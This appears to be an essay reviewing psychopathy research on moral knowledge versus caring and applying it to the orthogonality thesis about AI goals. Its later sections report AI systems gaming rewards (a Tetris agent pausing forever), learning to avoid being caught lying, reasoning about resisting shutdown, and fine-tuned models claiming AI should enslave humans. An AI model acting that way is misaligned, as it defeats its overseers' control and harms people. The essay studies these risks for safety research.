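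### Telling moral rules from conventions

Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would not be. Psychologists call the rule against hitting authority-independent because nobody in charge can make breaking it acceptable. In the moral/conventional task, researchers describe various transgressions and ask whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it.

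In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men in British high-security hospitals distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as breaking a dress code. The non-psychopathic men did, and the psychopathic men generally did not. The psychopathic men also referred less often to the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair thought that people without empathy could not see the difference between the two kinds of act.

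However, Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that someone who sees morality as just another set of rules should say that authorities can waive all of them. Blair's psychopathic men made the opposite mistake, tending to say that authorities could waive none. Blair explained this as an attempt to seem reformed in the hope of early release. If so, we can learn little from their answers about what they understood.

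Later researchers tested 115 adolescent boys in secure care and young offenders' institutions in north-west England. According to Levy, highly psychopathic boys could tell moral from conventional transgressions, although they did not reliably base the distinction on whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl changed the task in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) so that offenders could not impress anyone by condemning everything. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions and told them that half would be wrong even if no rule prohibited them. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders sorted the list, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did.

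Levy objects that this version made the task easier by telling the offenders how many transgressions belonged in each category. Levy also objects that it asked what normal people would think, so offenders could succeed by predicting other people's opinions, much as an anthropologist can learn what a society condemns without sharing its morals. Intelligence should help with that kind of learning, and Levy reports that it explained 54 percent of the variation in the answers, a large share for a distinction that three-year-olds can draw. More callous offenders did worse, and Levy suggests that they had no feelings to guide them when they could not work out the answer.

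Levy concludes that psychopathic people may know the rules without believing them. This is a good objection to using the study against moral rationalism, since a rational amoralist must have sincere moral beliefs. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that people can have moral knowledge without moral values, because someone who can predict what others will condemn has that knowledge even if they do not share the view.

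The task may also fail to measure moral understanding. Permission can sometimes make hitting acceptable, as it does between boxers. People who believe that morality consists of God's commands think it depends entirely on an authority, and it would be odd to say that they don't understand morality.

### Moral dilemmas and moral reasoning

Most research since then has used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the participant can save them by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the participant can save them by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find diverting more acceptable than pushing. If emotion makes people reluctant to push, callous people should be more willing to do it.

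In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than by direct contact, and the psychopathic offenders did not differ significantly from the others.

The dilemmas could not fully support the title, because the men were asked "Would you do this?", which concerns conduct rather than right and wrong. The groups were also small. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between psychopathic offenders and men without convictions, the difference had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. Dolan (2024), in *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*, reports a similar result from 24 psychopathic patients and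 28 hospital staff in the Netherlands. The more impulsive patients were, if anything, less willing to cause avoidable harm by direct physical contact.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 people. A positive correlation meant that people higher in psychopathy gave less typical or less advanced moral answers. The average correlation was .14, with a 95 percent interval from .06 to .22, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in moral answers. This may be too high, because the 20 published samples averaged .18 and the seven unpublished ones .03, although the difference just missed statistical significance. The results also varied widely (*I*² = 85 percent), and even the correlations in four samples from a single research team ranged from −.33 to .29.

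A separate analysis covered questionnaires about which moral concerns people consider relevant when they judge an act. The table combines the two.

| Measure | Average correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one person for several | .16* |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | .10 |
| Concern about harm | −.26* |
| Concern about fairness | −.17* |
| Concern about purity | −.15* |
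| Concern about authority | −.14* |
| Concern about loyalty | −.07 |

\* Statistically significant.

The correlation of .16 for sacrificial dilemmas is poor evidence that psychopathic people fail to understand morality, because many moral philosophers, who do understand it, would also sacrifice one person to save five.

Tests of moral reasoning are more relevant. In the most common one, people decide, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and rank possible reasons for their decision. More psychopathic people gave less priority to general principles such as human rights (−.22 in five samples) and slightly more to personal interests (.11 in two samples). But a person's ranking depends on which reasons matter to them as well as which ones they understand. Answers to the questionnaires on moral concerns depend even more on what people care about, and psychopathic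 people differed most in their concern about harm.

Total scores may again hide opposite effects. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, offenders' total PCL-R scores were unrelated to their moral decisions because the facets had opposing effects. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which the more callous men appealed to advanced moral reasons more often, while charming, impulsive and antisocial men did so less often. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that callous people cannot follow a moral argument, but the sample was very small, and callousness had the opposite effect among Aharoni and colleagues' 109 offenders.

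### Other people's standards and one's own

The best way to separate knowing what is right from caring about it is to ask about both. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy and colleagues asked 102 French students, nearly 90 percent of them women, what was acceptable in a dilemma and what they would do. Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do, but not what they judged acceptable.

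*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment with American online workers. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people misread society's standards, psychopathy should be equally related to both kinds of answer. If they know the standards and reject them, it should be related only to the personal answers. The results suggested that psychopathic people partly misread society's standards and partly reject them. However, some of the apparent misreading could be projection, because people often assume that others share their views.

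*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which more psychopathic people were worse at judging whether it was acceptable to frighten someone, but almost normal at judging physical harm. Their judgements about fear also predicted how readily they used aggression to get what they wanted.

The difference in how psychopathic people judge frightening others and injuring them is the best evidence that callousness is partly a failure of understanding. Someone who simply didn't care about others should tolerate both equally. The difference makes more sense if people learn how bad fear is partly by feeling it, and psychopathic people feel less of it. Even so, this failure concerns one kind of suffering and doesn't extend to most of morality.

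Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the forced-choice study, now argues that psychopathic people can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. For most people, a word such as "murder" triggers a negative response in under a second, too quickly to control. His *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* reports that this response was weak or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. In many legal systems, the insanity defence depends on whether defendants could appreciate that their act was wrong, so Sinnott-Armstrong thinks psychopaths should qualify for it.

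Whether this counts as a lack of understanding depends on the meaning of "appreciate". An automatic aversion to murder is more like a value than a piece of knowledge, and we would expect someone who knows that murder is wrong but doesn't care to lack it. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, similarly distinguishes being unaware of moral reasons from being unmoved by them. The priming results fit being unmoved at least as well as being unaware. People higher in psychopathy also care less about being a moral person, regardless of how they judge dilemmas.

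### Empathy on request

Psychopathic people might lack the capacity for empathy, or they might have it and seldom use it. Researchers have tried to tell these two possibilities apart by asking psychopathic offenders to empathise and scanning their brains while they try.

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders videos of hands, including one hand slapping another. When the offenders simply watched, brain regions associated with sharing other people's feelings were less active than in other men. When the researchers told them to feel with the person in the video, activity in these regions was about normal. This suggests the offenders could empathise but did not do so spontaneously.

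Jean Decety and colleagues found a less encouraging result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 prisoners pictures of painful situations and asked them to imagine the pain happening to themselves or to someone else. The 37 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R responded almost normally when they imagined themselves in pain, but unusually weakly when they imagined another person in pain. Because they had been told to imagine the other person, a lack of inclination does not easily explain the weak response, unless they made little effort.

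Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggest that psychopathic people notice another person's pain as quickly as anyone else. Their later response, which reflects continued attention, is much weaker. People in general can control this later response to some extent, and they judge others' feelings more accurately when paid to. Paying psychopathic people for accuracy would therefore be a good test of whether they lack the ability to read others' feelings or the interest in doing so.

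Activity in these brain regions is not the same as concern. Skin responses to pictures of suffering, another common measure, mostly reflect stress or fear. A psychopathic person may be less alarmed by someone else's pain, which is different from lacking sympathy, though many probably lack both. Questionnaires don't help much either. Psychopathic people often report normal levels of concern, but they may be lying or may not know themselves well.

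Together, the studies suggest a weakened emotional response that effort can sometimes restore. This fits the slightly lower emotional-intelligence scores described earlier. But the offenders seem to have known that the other person was in pain, so their deficit was mostly in reacting to that pain rather than recognizing it.

### Whether intelligence accounts for the results

Psychopathic people could seem morally ignorant because of lower intelligence, or use higher intelligence to work out the expected answer and hide real ignorance. Studies differ in how well they account for these possibilities. One of the most useful, *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* (2015), included 88 prisoners. The 28 highly psychopathic men and the 32 with low psychopathy scores had similar IQs and were about equally accurate in their moral evaluations.

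| Study | People | Intelligence | Relation between psychopathy and the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cima and colleagues | 72 men, 37 of them offenders | Known for only 20 offenders | No significant difference on dilemmas |
| *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* | 109 offenders | Measured, and predicted accuracy | None for total score, some for facets |
| *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* | 88 prisoners | Similar in the high and low groups (averages 94 and 97) | No significant difference in accuracy |
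| *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* | 121 prisoners | Groups matched (averages 97 to 103) | Weaker response to imagining another's pain |
| Marshall and colleagues | 4,376 people | Not tested as an explanation | Average correlation of .14 |

Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only seven of their psychopathic offenders, who averaged 82, and 13 of the other offenders, who averaged 93. The difference was not significant, but with only 20 men, that is not evidence that the groups were equally intelligent. If the psychopathic offenders were less intelligent, their normal answers would be more impressive, because they gave them despite that disadvantage.

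Psychopathy and intelligence are so weakly related that intelligence is unlikely to explain much of the small average correlation that Marshall and colleagues found. Among women in prison, those who were more psychopathic were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and general intellectual ability had no significant influence on their answers.

The matched groups are the most direct evidence that callous people of ordinary intelligence can know what others consider wrong. Hardly any of these prisoners can have been very intelligent. But among the 109 offenders, those with higher intelligence distinguished moral from conventional wrongs more accurately, so very intelligent psychopathic people probably know the rules especially well. The research on crime described earlier gives little reason to think they follow those rules more often.

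## What callous intelligent people can show about AI goals

Intelligent callous people show that a mind can reason well, at least at the human level, without caring about others. They can't show which goals AI systems will have, because that depends on how developers build and train those systems. They also can't show whether a mind's goals improve as it becomes more intelligent. Experiments that change an AI model's values directly are better evidence about AI, but they don't settle this last question either.

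### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. This skill can serve any end, so a brilliant AI's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or make as many paperclips as possible.

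Defining intelligence this way avoids the dispute over moral rationalism described earlier. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid slight pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and the thesis only requires intelligence in that sense.

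In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. He excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use, and goals about the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

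Bostrom uses "orthogonal" in the sense of the two axes of a graph, which can cause confusion because statisticians sometimes use the word to mean uncorrelated. Variables plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated, as height and weight are. His thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the minds that actually exist could still cluster in one corner of the graph.

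People therefore use the thesis to support three different claims: that highly intelligent minds with bad goals are possible, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among actual minds, and that greater intelligence does not push a mind towards good goals. Only the first is strictly Bostrom's thesis, but arguments about the danger of AI usually need more. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis could be true even if a superintelligent AI would very probably have good goals.

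### Why one person is enough

Armstrong notes that scientists' ethics have ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to Newton's vindictiveness. A few scientists were much worse, such as Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Armstrong argues that if even one human has ever had a goal, an AI could have it too, since one way to make such an AI would be to copy that person's brain in software.

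Biased samples don't matter for this argument, so Cleckley's unusual patients are good evidence. Even if the earlier estimate of 320 highly intelligent and highly psychopathic people per million were ten times too high, any large country would have thousands of them. Many probably know which acts others consider wrong, so ignorance does not explain their callousness.

However, these people show only that high human intelligence can go with little concern for others. They still want ordinary human things, such as money, sex, excitement and admiration, and nobody has ever cared only about paperclips. Bostrom describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. On this scale, the difference between a callous genius and a kind one is also small.

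Armstrong has other arguments for stranger goals. People will work hard at almost anything if someone holds a gun to their head, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. A designer could build the worker and the gunman into one AI, which would then competently pursue whatever the gunman part demanded. Armstrong also argues that anyone who rejects the thesis has to believe there is a goal that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce in a capable agent, even if a whole society spent a million years trying. This is a good argument about possibility, but it doesn't depend on callous people.

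One might object that some goals are necessary for becoming intelligent in the first place. Dung considers it an open question whether an AI could learn a wide range of difficult real-world tasks under just any system of rewards. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes a useful distinction in *Two subsystems*, part of an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes thinks an innate drive such as curiosity may be essential for general intelligence, but he does not put an innate drive to be kind to one's friends in that category. Callous people support him on kindness, since they manage to learn language, arithmetic and everything else an IQ test requires. (They did, however, mostly learn these things from people who were not callous.)

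### What the correlations add

The claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated is nearly right, at least for callousness in humans. The correlations described earlier are tiny, and if anything, intelligent people are very slightly less callous.

We cannot extend these correlations to AI, because people all have the same basic brain design, nearly all of them grow up among other people, and their intelligence covers a narrow range. Even if the linear trend continued far beyond that range, Michels's average correlation of −.075 would predict only that someone with an IQ of 400, 20 standard deviations above the mean, would be 1.5 standard deviations below average in psychopathy. About 1 person in 15 is already less psychopathic than that. An IQ of 400 also has no real meaning, and nothing suggests that the trend stays linear that far.

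Among AI systems, the correlation between capability and good values would depend on what developers choose to build, so neither a positive nor a negative correlation would contradict Bostrom's thesis. If companies gave their most capable models the most training in good behaviour, because those models could do the most damage, the correlation would be positive even if capability did nothing to improve values. If companies instead skipped this training in a rush to release their best models, the correlation could be negative.

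*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version says that almost any combination of intelligence level and goal can occur in at least some environment, while the strong version says it can occur in every environment. Human data come only from human societies, which are a small set of environments, so they cannot establish the strong version.

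### Whether intelligence improves goals

A correlation across a population does not show what happens when one mind becomes more capable. The fastest typists, for example, may make the fewest mistakes because they are the most skilled, but any one of them will make more mistakes by typing faster. Similarly, intelligence and callousness could have a near-zero correlation across people even if each person would become kinder, or more callous, as their intelligence increased.

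To test this in humans, researchers would have to raise some people's intelligence and see whether their values changed. Education raises test scores somewhat, but schools also teach values, so if students became kinder, it would be hard to tell whether higher intelligence was the reason.

The main theoretical reason to expect no improvement is that an agent judges a possible new goal by the goal it already has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip-making AI that considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, and greater intelligence only makes the AI better at recognizing this, so it keeps its goal.

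An intelligent agent does sometimes have reason to change its goals. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, it offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because this results in more paperclips. In a friendlier case from Bostrom, others can inspect an agent's goals and will only trade with it if it really cares about keeping its promises, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might make itself honest. Callous people rarely have this incentive because nobody can read their minds, so they only need to seem honest. If AI systems could reliably inspect one another, human experience would be a poor guide to their goals.

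Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, have another reason to expect intelligence to improve goals. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to understand mathematics, and that an AI able to discover mathematical facts could discover moral facts too. Dung replies that an AI could know what is right without wanting to do it, and suggests that psychopaths may be real examples of this. Philosophers who think that sincere moral judgement requires motivation would say that an AI that called killing wrong and then killed everyone had not really judged it wrong, which Dung observes is not comforting.

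The philosopher Peter Railton argues for the opposite conclusion. According to Dung, he takes psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence that people learn to respond to moral reasons and to other kinds of evidence together. If so, an AI with high general intelligence might also tend to acquire moral sensitivity. The deficits may be real, but psychopathy is so weakly linked to lower intelligence that intelligence hardly limits who can be callous. A similar link may be stronger in AI systems, but the human evidence gives no particular reason to think so.

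### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. But when they say that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If so, the two claims do not form a valid argument together.

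Müller and Cannon use the example of a game-playing program. Existing programs play chess and Go far better than any human, but they are harmless because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program able to think this broadly would stop before considering whether winning is worth it. An adult playing chess with a child, for example, can decide that it would be better to let the child win.

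Häggström answers that the AI could consider the question but would judge it by its current goal. By the standard of a program that cares only about winning, killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent AI could not see that another goal was more worthwhile. Häggström replied that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had making paperclips as its final goal, only something like "make paperclips until you find a better goal".

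This reply is consistent, but partly true by definition, since it involves reinterpreting any change of heart as the result of a deeper goal that was there all along. We can't use it to predict whether future AI systems will have fixed goals, like the imagined paperclip maker, or vague goals that they revise, like most people.

Human data are only partly relevant to this dispute. An IQ test gives people the goal of finding the right answer and measures how well they achieve it. It does not measure how well they reflect on what they want from life. A near-zero correlation between IQ and callousness is therefore compatible with a strong link between kindness and the ability to reflect on one's goals, an ability these studies did not measure.

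Intelligent callous people have general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, or at least its human version. They can step back from a task, compare their goals and see themselves as others do, and some remain callous anyway. The ability to reflect on goals therefore does not guarantee good ones, although it may help. Müller and Cannon also ask whether anyone can have moral insight without moral motivation. Research on psychopathy suggests that people can, at least if knowing what others condemn counts as insight.

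### Byrnes's ruthless AI

Byrnes goes further and argues that powerful AI will be callous unless someone finds a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he begins by noting that an AI able to run a company or invent a new science cannot be choosing its actions at random. He thinks it must find the few actions that work either by imitating skilled humans or by searching for actions that bring about the results it wants.

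A system that searches for ways to get a result will use any means available. If its goal is for people to be happy, it may drug them. If its developers punish it for lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught. As evidence, Byrnes cites years of experience with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. One program, set to play Tetris without losing, paused the game forever.

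Humans also pursue results, but most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolved separately from the ability to plan. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he proposes that the human brain has an "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when others think well of them. Imagining another person's reaction has the same effect, so people take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching. Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths may lack this reward.

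Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes an observer without social drives watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. It may even work out what Ahmed wants, as a hunter works out what an animal will do, but none of this gives it a reason to care about him. Byrnes thinks minds see other people this way by default, and that ordinary human concern needs a special explanation.

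The research on callous people supports part of this argument. If concern for others came from general intelligence, callous people would score much lower on intelligence tests, and they do not. Their weaker responses to other people's pain and fear also suggest that something more specific is missing. But this does not show that callousness is the default for every intelligent system. Humans, the only species known to have this level of intelligence, are also intensely social, and their intelligence and concern for others may have evolved together because living in groups rewards both. Callous individuals show that an adult can be intelligent without much concern for others, but not that a whole species could have evolved intelligence that way.

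The comparison with sociopaths is also imprecise. Psychopathic people are often reckless, and many can respond to another person's pain when asked to. The AI that Byrnes fears would plan carefully and have no concern for others that anyone could appeal to. Comparing it to intelligent psychopaths may therefore make it seem more familiar and less dangerous than it would be.

### Where an AI's kindness might come from

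If human kindness depends on specific social emotions, an AI would need another source of kindness, and human text may be one. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people with ordinary social feelings, and they pick up human-like behaviour by doing so. Byrnes agrees that imitation does not make models ruthless by default.

Heylighen (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He also thinks that separating intelligence from values would make any mind helpless, because no mind can check every fact and possible action, and it needs values to judge which ones matter. He sees no inner drive towards survival or power in language models, since their goals come from users' requests.

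Heylighen is probably right that a mind needs some way to decide what is relevant, but it need not be a morally good one. Callous people can decide this effectively by considering what benefits them. His claim about language models is harder to judge, because later training might separate values from knowledge even if a model learned both from the same text.

Byrnes expects later training to do that. In a made-up example from 2025, he put a model's chance of finding a difficult mathematical proof at 1 in 10⁵⁰ at first, 0.1 percent after it has learned to predict text, and 30 percent after further training, mostly from rewards for correct answers. Learning to predict text thus accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance improves. If rewards supplied much more of a model's ability, Byrnes thinks the niceness learned from human text would fade. He adds that training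 a model to behave nicely does not easily distinguish real niceness from pretence, much as psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care may only teach them to fake empathy better.

In the comments on Byrnes's 2026 essay, one reader objected that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns new things. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and an AI might do the same. Byrnes replied that an AI making discoveries over a long period needs some external test of which ideas are worth keeping, and that repeated training on this test would gradually swamp everything else. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

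Others hope to give AI something closer to human feelings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how developers might use human-like social instincts. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that researchers at the University of Southern California have suggested giving AI a sense of its own vulnerability. Vulnerability alone seems unlikely to be enough, since callous people are mortal too.

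### Changing a model's values by training

Researchers can change an AI model's values and see what happens to its abilities, which they cannot do with a person. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or other ways of harming people.

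The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The change therefore happened because the assistant in the examples seemed to be deceiving someone, not because of the flawed code itself.

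*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes it less likely that the damage was a general breakdown, in which the model lost its good values along with its ability to think. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, while more than 99 percent of their answers remained coherent. The models had clearly not stopped working, though coherence is a crude measure of ability, since a model could lose some skill at mathematics without becoming incoherent.

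The change is also easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

These results count against Heylighen's claim that the thesis does not apply to language models. The models had learned human values and knowledge from the same text, but a little extra training changed the values they expressed and left most of their abilities in place. Training in one kind of deception also affected a model's answers about quite different subjects, which shows that its values are connected. This may be because the model had learned from human text that people who deceive in one way tend to be bad in others.

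Betley and colleagues compared copies of the same model that differed only in their last stage of training, so they could be confident that the training caused the change. Psychologists compare people whose genes, schooling and life histories all differ, so they cannot tell which of these produced a correlation or hid one. No comparable experiment on people is possible. The closest cases are brain injuries that change someone's personality but spare their intelligence, and researchers cannot choose who has them.

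Like personality questionnaires, the AI experiments are limited because they mostly measure what the subject says. A model that talks about enslaving humanity may be playing a villain and might not pursue that goal if it had the chance, and a model that gives kind answers may do so only because its training rewarded them.

They also change values and measure the effect on ability, whereas the claim that intelligence does not improve goals is about the effect of ability on values. To test that claim, researchers could train copies of one model to different levels of ability, give each copy the same training in values, and compare how the copies behave when they have reason to believe that nobody is watching. If the more capable copies behaved better, that would suggest that greater ability improves values in models of that kind. If they behaved worse, that would support Byrnes's prediction.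 The result might still depend on how the researchers raised the models' ability, since rewarding success could affect values differently from training on more human text.
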